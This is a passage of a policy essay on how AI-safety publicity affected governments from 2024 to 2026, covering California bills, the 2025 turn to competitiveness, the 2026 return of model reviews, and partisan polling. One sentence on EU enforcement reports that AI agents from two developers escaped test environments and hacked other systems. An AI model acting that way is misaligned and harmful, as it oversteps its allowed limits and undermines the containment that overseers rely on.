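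Independent checking took longer still. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for licensing outside organisations to assess AI models. The state has until 2028 to set the criteria, and developers may choose whether to use the system. The law enacts one of the expert report's main recommendations, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. McNerney, the bill's sponsor, said that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity". Two years after the veto, this was an acceptable thing to say about a bill the governor had just signed. Newsom said that the technology's potential consequences demanded action from "every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

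These costs count against publicity only if quieter advocates could have avoided them. A bill with the same fines, audits and limits on release would have threatened the same companies even if its supporters had never mentioned extinction in public. Advocates might have got something like SB 53 in 2024 by asking for less, but that would have meant changing their demands, not their publicity. SB 53 may also have depended on the earlier fight. Newsom credited SB 1047 with having "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers, and he commissioned the report instead of signing the bill. Without a controversial bill to veto, he would have had less reason to promise an alternative.

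The early caution gets more support from the methods that worked. SB 1047's opponents won with the help of a lobbyist the governor trusted and friends in Congress, even though its supporters had better polls, famous scientists and film stars. In 2025 Wiener worked more closely with the governor. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes him thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". That is a good argument for quiet work, but Wiener was negotiating over a subject that his defeated bill had already made famous.

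## Why governments turned from safety to competitiveness in 2025

Newsom's veto affected only one state, but four months later the new federal government scrapped the main national policy on AI safety, and Britain and the European Union changed direction within weeks. In Europe, governments mostly kept their work on extreme risks and dropped rules on bias, privacy and compensation that they had made for other reasons. The US government cut some of both. This counts against one argument for the early caution about publicity, that two years of extinction warnings had worn governments out. If that were the cause, we would expect governments to have dropped their work on extreme risks first.

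### Trump's repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was only partly about frontier models. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, according to Defense One (2024). It also led to guidance on how federal agencies use AI in areas such as welfare benefits, and to a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes.

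Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. In the new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he gave two main reasons. He said American AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the country should increase its "global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. The word "safe" appears in the new order only where it cites the title of Biden's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours AI safeguards, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's policies and that the new order was a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy.

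Trump had promised the repeal more than a year earlier. The Washington Times (2024) reports that at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party (2024) included the promise to repeal the order in its platform the following July. It called the order "dangerous" and accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The complaint about leftwing ideas fits Biden's rules on discrimination much better than the requirement to report safety tests, which has no obvious connection with the left.

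The extinction warnings may still have mattered indirectly, because they probably encouraged Biden to issue the executive order that Trump later repealed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order itself had done the political damage. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he argued that Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" by issuing 110 pages of policy on his own authority, just as support for a law was growing in both parties.

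Thierer co-wrote a long attack on extreme AI rhetoric in the same year, so he had reason to blame the doomers, but he blamed Biden for bypassing Congress. His account gives some support to those who were cautious about publicity, because a slower route through Congress might have produced a policy that was harder to repeal, although it was Biden who chose to act alone.

### The Paris summit

France had moved away from safety before any American official spoke in Paris. On 10 and 11 February 2025 it hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit and named it the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the British had limited Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries, while the French invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. At the summit, President Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment and talked about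 AI as a force for progress. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, talked about Europe's chances of leading the field. Both leaders wanted to attract investment, and talking about safety was a poor way to do that.

Vice President Vance's host at the Paris summit already agreed with much of his message. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the world's best, stay free of ideological bias and make workers more productive without replacing them. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He complained specifically about the EU's laws on online content and privacy, and about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

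The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration. The declaration had little to do with AI risk, though many people took the refusal as a rejection of AI safety. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a text that the Council of the European Union circulated four days before the summit ended, lists six priorities: access for poorer countries, openness and ethics, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. It has one short paragraph praising the work at Bletchley and at a second summit in Seoul, but nothing about extinction or loss of control.

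The American and British governments seem to have had opposite objections to the declaration. The Americans gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reports that they disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity and the environment. The British complained that it was too weak. A spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided hard questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The British minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation to a member of the House of Lords five months later. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. A government's refusal to sign is therefore a poor measure of how seriously it took AI risk.

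Britain's explanation may not be the whole truth. An associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what the government disagreed with. A British source quoted by PYMNTS said the problem was particular wording that Britain could not change. Downing Street denied following Washington, but ministers wanted to avoid American tariffs. After the summit, the government also announced an indefinite delay to a promised AI bill. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* questions the popular theory that Britain did all this to please Trump, and looks for domestic causes, above all the hope that AI would revive economic growth.

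### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute will focus on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

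When the UK government launched its AI institute in 2023, it wanted the institute to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. eWeek calls the institute's new focus in 2025 a significant departure, but Technology Secretary Peter Kyle kept the extreme risks in its remit and excluded the social harms. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". Ten days later he told MPs, in a statement the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said other teams in his department would deal with bias.

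Kyle also stressed that the scientists were not "looking into freedom of speech", although almost nobody in Britain had accused them of it. Vance had complained about censorship that week, so Kyle may have been reassuring Washington. If so, American objections to content moderation helped remove the word "safety" from the name of a body that mostly worked on something else. Advocates' choice of a word that also covered online speech and offensive chatbots worked against them.

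The United States followed on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had restricted innovators under the pretext of national security. The old institute had no regulatory power, so his complaint was more about the Biden administration in general than about the institute.

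CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the change as a new name for the same core mission.

But Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention loss of control. His list gives only examples, so CAISI could still study it, but the word "demonstrable" suggests he thought some of the earlier warnings were speculative. His instruction is one of the few signs in these documents that doubts about AI risk affected what a government does, and not only how its ministers talk.

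### Europe's liability proposal and the digital omnibus

On the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission decided to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. It had proposed the directive in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, for people who had suffered ordinary kinds of damage. Somebody who sues over a decision made with AI usually has to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the loss, and both are hard to prove when only the company knows how the system works. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive would have let a court order the company to hand over technical documents if the claim was plausible. Once the claimant had proved fault and damage, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the damage, unless the company showed otherwise.

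The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the AI liability directive was "No foreseeable agreement", according to an annex to its plans for the year quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reports that the Commission added the directive to its list of withdrawals only in the final version, after Vance's criticism of regulation in Paris.

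Both accounts may be right. According to Verfassungsblog, the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit, and members of one European Parliament committee disagreed about whether it was needed. But the Commission still supported it in July 2024, when it sent a revised text to the Parliament and the member states, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Vance may have influenced the timing of a withdrawal that was likely anyway. His speech gave the Commission no reason to connect the directive with extinction, and such a reason would be hard to find.

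The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) lists 37 proposals for withdrawal and promises a "more competitive" Europe. More than half of its planned new laws have simplification as a major aim. *European Commission issues work programme for 2025*, by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, notes that the Commission also dropped regulations on the privacy of electronic communications and on patents. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called the result a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only the largest technology companies.

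WiredGov's *EU Commission Publishes its Work Programme for 2025* reported in February that the Commission was already planning a further package of simpler digital rules for the end of the year. The Commission published this "digital omnibus" in November 2025. The main change to the AI Act was a delay of up to 16 months to the rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also proposed to relax parts of European privacy law.

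The omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025 and include assessing and reducing the risk of losing control of a model. They are the part of the Act closest to the warnings of 2023, and the Commission could easily have used the omnibus to delay them if it had tired of such warnings.

### Ideology, growth and China

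The Republican attack on left-wing ideology explains the American repeal well, since Trump and the party platform both made it before the election and the new order repeats it. It explains much less of the change in Europe. Neither Macron nor von der Leyen saw AI rules as left-wing ideology, and the British government was left of centre.

European leaders were more worried about growth. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report called *The Future of European Competitiveness*. He blamed Europe's slow growth largely on its weakness in digital technology, and counted the privacy rules and the AI Act among the burdens on young companies. The Commission's plans for 2025 follow his argument closely, even in areas such as patents, where nobody had warned of catastrophe. In Munich, Kyle presented AI as a way to end "a decade of slow growth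 and stagnant productivity". These economic problems began before ChatGPT, so governments would have looked for rules to cut even if advocates had stayed quiet.

DeepSeek explains less of this turn than it first appears to. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company released the model that alarmed American investors. Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, but he had promised to do so 13 months earlier. Concern about rivalry with China was also older than the model. The Washington Examiner reported in 2024 that critics of Biden's order thought it endangered America's lead. DeepSeek probably made that argument more urgent by the time of the Paris summit, where Vance warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states.

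Competition with China also gave governments a reason to test more models. After mentioning DeepSeek in Munich, Kyle told the British institute to examine models "wherever they come from". Lutnick wanted CAISI to look for security flaws and hidden foreign influence in Chinese systems. A government that fears a rival's AI needs people who can test it, and the safety institutes were the obvious place to find them. This helps explain why both institutes survived 2025, even as their governments removed the word "safety" from their names.

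### Signs of weariness with the warnings

Vance's line that the AI future will not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" is the most famous evidence that governments had lost patience. He said it in a passage about electricity, just after complaining that America's friends were closing factories and driving reliable power off their grids. He contrasted the hand-wringing with building power plants and chip factories. The phrase may refer to people who fear extinction, to European regulators or to both. He ended by comparing AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which was dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. According to a full transcript by lmmx (2025), *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, he added that his argument did not mean forgetting every concern about safety.

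The influence of the 2023 warnings is clearer in another part of the speech. Vance told the other leaders that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, they should ask whom the rules would benefit. He was making the accusation of regulatory capture, which was easier to make after company heads had signed the statement on extinction, so the speech shows that publicity did some harm.

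Vance's American admirers took his speech as an attack on Europe. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises it for rejecting "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. A commentator who thought doomers were its main target would probably have described it differently.

Kyle was more direct in his Munich speech. He said that Britain rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists" because it is optimistic about AI. A few minutes later he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The publicity had made doomsayers unpopular enough that a minister could gain by distancing himself from them. But he still accepted their central claim, and he was about to spend public money in response to it.

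If governments had changed policy out of weariness, we would expect some kinds of work to have been affected more than others. The table compares how each government treated its rules on ordinary harms and its work on extreme risks.

| Decision | Official reason | Ordinary harms | Extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Ideological bias, American dominance | Officials had to review policies on bias and on agencies' own use of AI | The duty to report safety tests ended |
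| British institute renamed, February 2025 | Security and growth | The institute stopped covering bias, but gained a team on crime | Work on weapons, hacking and human control continued |
| EU liability proposal withdrawn, February 2025 | No agreement in sight | People harmed by AI lost a proposed right to evidence | No change |
| American institute renamed, June 2025 | Innovation, an end to "censorship" | Not part of the new task list | Testing for weapons and hacking continued, without any mention of loss of control |
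| EU digital omnibus, November 2025 | Simpler rules, late standards | Rules on hiring, credit and similar uses postponed | Duties for frontier models kept their dates |

Only the two American decisions weakened work on extreme risks, and Trump's repeal removed that work along with everything else Biden had ordered. Governments may have kept their other work on extreme risks because they could describe it as national security, without believing that AI might cause extinction. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if governments had grown tired of warnings about extreme risks. Much of what they gave up in 2025 mattered more to the critics who accused safety advocates of distracting attention from present harms.

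Officials do not always publish their real reasons, so these documents cannot rule out that Trump's advisers were privately tired of warnings about AI doom. David Sacks, who helped oversee the review of Biden's policies, sounded that way by August. But he and his colleagues were carrying out a promise Trump had made before Sacks joined the government. At most, this evidence suggests that the warnings affected the tone of the turn to competitiveness and, in CAISI's case, perhaps some of its content.

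### The return of oversight in 2026

The American turn lasted less than a year and a half. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in spring 2026, Trump signed an order on 2 June asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for a security review, as the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports. A poll taken the following week by the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute found that 68 per cent of likely voters supported a formal review before companies widely released the most advanced models. Trump's order did not require such a review. It gave the government access up to 30 days before release and stated that it did not create a licence.

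The government soon went further in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* treated these events as de facto licensing. Biden's officials had never made a company withdraw a model. The Trump administration had begun by attacking Biden's order as a barrier to innovation, but it then imposed a much heavier burden than that order on one of America's leading developers.

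Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the omnibus left unchanged. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. European legislators had set the timetable for enforcement in 2024, and the competitiveness campaign never changed it, so this was not much of a reversal.

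On 30 November Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, called for an international agreement to always keep humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and he plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Kyle had already said in 2025 that losing control must be avoided at all costs, so the call is less of a return to Bletchley than it sounds. The larger change was that a prime minister now wanted to be known for saying it. Burnham has still not committed to an early AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September.

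These events suggest a limit on how much the turn of 2025 harmed advocates. Even if extinction warnings were entirely to blame for Trump's repeal, which the evidence does not support, they would have left advocates without a federal policy on access to frontier models for a little over 16 months. During that time, CAISI could still test models if their developers agreed. If advocates had permanently lost their credibility with governments, they would have waited much longer for a new policy.

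Sixteen months may still be a long time in AI. In that time, companies went from models officials could treat as ordinary products to one officials considered a national security risk, and the government had to improvise its response. A public system running since 2023 would probably have been fairer to small developers than the government's secret framework, and easier for outsiders to check.

The recovery may also not last, because officials returned to the subject after seeing what the models could do, not because they had reconsidered the arguments of 2023. They worried mainly about hacking. If better defences ease that worry, a government that never accepted the arguments about loss of control has little reason to keep its reviews. Trump was calling fears of AI catastrophe a hoax three months after he signed the order.

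## Has AI risk become a partisan issue in the United States?

When a president calls fears of AI catastrophe a hoax, his supporters may come to see those fears as the other party's cause. People who urged caution about publicity before 2023 were afraid of this kind of partisan coding. It can affect how worried voters are, what laws they want or how politicians behave, without necessarily affecting all three. By autumn 2026 Democratic voters were clearly more alarmed about AI than Republicans. Yet majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate it, and the largest fight over AI law in Congress had divided Republicans.

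### How worried each party's voters are

Republicans were at least as worried as Democrats in 2023. A poll for the AI Policy Institute that year found that 78 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. An advocate wrote on a forum that it was nice to see a topic that didn't seem polarised, and another replied that there was still time for it to become so.

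The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats said it did in 2023. By June 2025, the figures were 50 and 51 per cent.

Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Liberals and conservatives also diverged over extinction. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.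 In September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent.

The share of conservatives worried about extinction hardly changed in three years. If mockery from accelerationists and White House advisers had persuaded conservatives that the danger was imaginary, that share should have fallen. The mockery may still have prevented a rise, since AI became far more capable in those years and only liberals became more worried. But more than two in five conservatives were still worried at about the time Trump called the fear a hoax.

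The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference between the parties in the share of people who thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. In May, YouGov (2026) found a modest gap over whether AI is developing too fast. In September, the AP-NORC Center found a much larger gap on nearly the same question, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

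| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | YouGov |
| May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% | YouGov |
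| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| September 2026 | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |

The Wisconsin figure includes people who think AI is only somewhat risky, and YouGov's figure for very serious risks presumably leaves most of them out. The parties therefore seem to differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. But the polls were also taken two months apart, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came between them.

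The answers to the two questions about speed are harder to reconcile. Republicans may have become less worried over the summer. But AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which could remind people of the race with China, and it recruits its panel at random, while YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. Wording doesn't always matter, though. In 2023 YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause. Support was 58 per cent in the group given no arguments, 61 per cent in the group given arguments in favour and 60 per cent in the group given arguments on both sides.

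The gap also depends on the kind of harm, and it is widest for harms the parties already disagreed about before AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the shares of each party who expected AI to have a bad effect over the next ten years differed by 21 points for the environment and 16 for jobs, but only nine each for privacy and children's safety online. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decisions, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

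When AP-NORC asked what the government should make a priority, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans chose keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important. This is weak evidence about how worried they are, because people can support that aim without believing that AI might escape control. But it suggests that neither party's voters see the aim as belonging to the other party.

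### What voters want the government to do

Republican and Democratic voters differ less over rules for AI than over how alarming it is. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, four in five registered voters said protecting the public should come before promoting innovation, and the parties were only six points apart (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal review of the most advanced models before release (Miami Herald, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). The question was worded fairly plainly, and such a review is close to what safety advocates have long wanted.

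In September, 86 per cent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With so few opponents, Republicans and Democrats cannot have taken opposite sides. Even if Republicans were 30 per cent of those polled and every opponent was a Republican, only 30 per cent of Republicans would have been opposed.

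Questions about how well the government is doing produce a different pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how confident people were that the government would regulate AI effectively, both in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in February 2026, when Donald Trump was.

| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
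| 2024 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | Pew Research Center |
| February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | Pew Research Center |
| February–March 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| May 2026 | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara |
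| June 2026 | The government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | Miami Herald |
| June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Between Pew's two polls, distrust rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. The most likely reason is the change of president. Saying the government has done too little is partly a judgement on Trump, so a Republican who wants strict rules but trusts Trump to write them may answer that the government has done about the right amount. Even so, by summer 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

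In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said that she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The gap between the same Democrats and Republicans was only 24 points on whether the government had done too little, which shows how strongly people respond to a politician's name.

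Opinions of the AI companies have also begun to follow the White House. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The gap also shifted towards Republicans for most other AI companies. Anthropic, the company that talks most about AI risk, had a gap of only one point, although Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products earlier that year. If ordinary voters strongly associated warnings of catastrophe with one party, one might expect Anthropic's gap to be larger. But many people know little about the company. In October, 83 per cent of Americans did not recognise the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

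Navigator's polls also suggest that a leader can move his party quickly. In December 2025, Republicans who viewed AI favourably outnumbered those who viewed it unfavourably by 17 points. By September 2026, the month of the loudest extinction warnings since 2023, unfavourable views led by one point. Trump then held a summit with technology companies and said that they should regulate themselves, and in early October favourable views were ahead again, by 15 points. One month's change in one party is limited evidence, Navigator did not test what caused it, and most Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit. Still, if the warnings alarmed Republicans, the alarm seems to have faded within weeks.

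Policies can also divide the parties. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Many Republicans share MIRI's fear, but most reject internationally coordinated policies like the worldwide halt MIRI wants.

### The partisan triggers

A study of state legislators offers an explanation of why some AI questions divide the parties and others do not. For Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a journal article of 2026, 129 legislators in 44 states answered a survey between December 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers also followed AI laws through three state legislatures. They identify four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can make legislators vote with their party:

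1. How people define the problem
2. Which policy tools they propose
3. Who takes part
4. Which existing area of policy the issue joins, such as policing, education or consumer protection

In the survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans considered the social and ethical risks of AI a major concern, and 65 per cent of all respondents preferred to start regulating at once. The parties disagreed about how to regulate. Formal government regulation appealed to 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans; most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators the researchers contacted replied, and about 43 of those were Democrats, so the exact percentages mean little, though the large differences are more reliable.

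These triggers have affected legislation. In 2019 a Republican in Idaho proposed barring courts from using software to predict which defendants would reoffend or flee unless it had been shown to be free of bias. Some legislators denied there was any racial bias to correct. The sponsor dropped the bias requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail, had helped draft it.

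In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with civil rights groups in favour and insurance associations opposed. A year later, some Republicans there supported a heavier form of regulation, a law restricting facial recognition in schools and policing. That bill covered several dangers besides racial bias, and six academics had spoken or written in favour of it.

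None of these laws concerned extinction, so applying the triggers to the warnings of 2023 requires some guesswork. The warnings seem unlikely to have set off the trigger that concerns how people define the problem. Legislators of both parties were more willing to act on a new danger that AI had created than on an old dispute that it might make worse, and loss of control is a new danger that no party had a position on. The arguments that did set off this trigger were mostly about bias. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he considered left-wing ideology. Republicans had complained about rules on discrimination and online speech since before the pause letter, and those complaints had little to do with extinction.

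The proposed licences, compulsory tests and limits on release are all formal regulation, which Republican legislators liked much less than Democrats did. Advocates would have met the same resistance if they had made these demands quietly. Softer rules on the same danger have passed without a partisan fight. An early version of California's SB 53, a bill about catastrophic risk, passed the state senate by 37 votes to none. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted for it.

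The people involved probably did more damage than the warnings themselves. Famous scientists should have helped, since legislators in both parties were willing to consult academics about AI's ethical risks. But many safety groups depended on donors who gave to Democrats, and the groups' most important success in Washington was Biden's executive order. According to Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans also pay attention to an industry when it is united and well organised. In 2022 the only AI developer that testified in Colorado was isolated and had little lobbying experience, but by 2025 the developers and their investors had super PACs.

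The fourth trigger was that Biden's order also put the testing of frontier models in the same document as rules on discrimination. This tied AI safety to an area of policy that Republicans already opposed. Publicity contributed to the extent that it encouraged Biden to act, but he could have acted on the extinction warnings without combining the two subjects.

Labour is harder to assign to one party, and either could take up the issue. In early 2026, half of employed Democrats and about a third of employed Republicans told Annenberg that they were worried about losing work to AI. But similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a priority, and some of the Republicans who most distrust AI companies talk about jobs constantly.

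### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

The fight over preempting state AI laws is the best test of how politicians behave. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws on AI, with no federal rules to replace them. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain.

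Republicans led the resistance to the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argued that states should be free to try their own rules. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had already voted for the bill, but said she had not known about this provision and would have opposed it, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years.

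Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for such laws and for children's safety. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying that it could let large technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

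Senators agreed less than the count suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was certain to lose, and others who had supported it did the same. The vote mattered because enough Republicans had joined a united Democratic party to defeat a proposal that the technology industry and the White House both wanted.

Safety advocates had also lobbied against the moratorium, but the senators mostly talked about children, artists and states' rights. Greene came closest to raising the fear of losing control of AI. The coalition succeeded because its members did not need to agree about AI risk. This supports the approach of advocates who would rather start with other people's concerns than with extinction.

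Voters were not especially attached to state laws either. In an Annenberg survey in early 2026, 15 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans said states should take the lead on regulating AI, while 57 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans preferred the federal government. These results don't support the moratorium, which would have left most AI companies with neither state nor federal rules. According to Government Technology, a University of Maryland survey released after the vote found that majorities in both parties favoured several proposed regulations.

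### The executive order of December 2025

Later in July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to revive the idea of withholding federal money from states with strict AI laws. In November, Trump called for a single national standard, and Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but they gave up in early December after other Republicans objected.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had pointed out a few days earlier. So Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. He also asked his advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a federal law that would override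 many state rules, but not those on child safety.

The order's main example of a bad law is Colorado's 2024 law to prevent discrimination by AI systems, which Trump argued could force AI models to give false answers. A draft that leaked in November also criticized California's SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophe, but the final order left that passage out. Some people in the White House clearly wanted to make AI risk a political target, but Trump justified the order in public with the older dispute about bias. Colorado has since become the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

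The parties came closer to a bargain in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would preempt state laws for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

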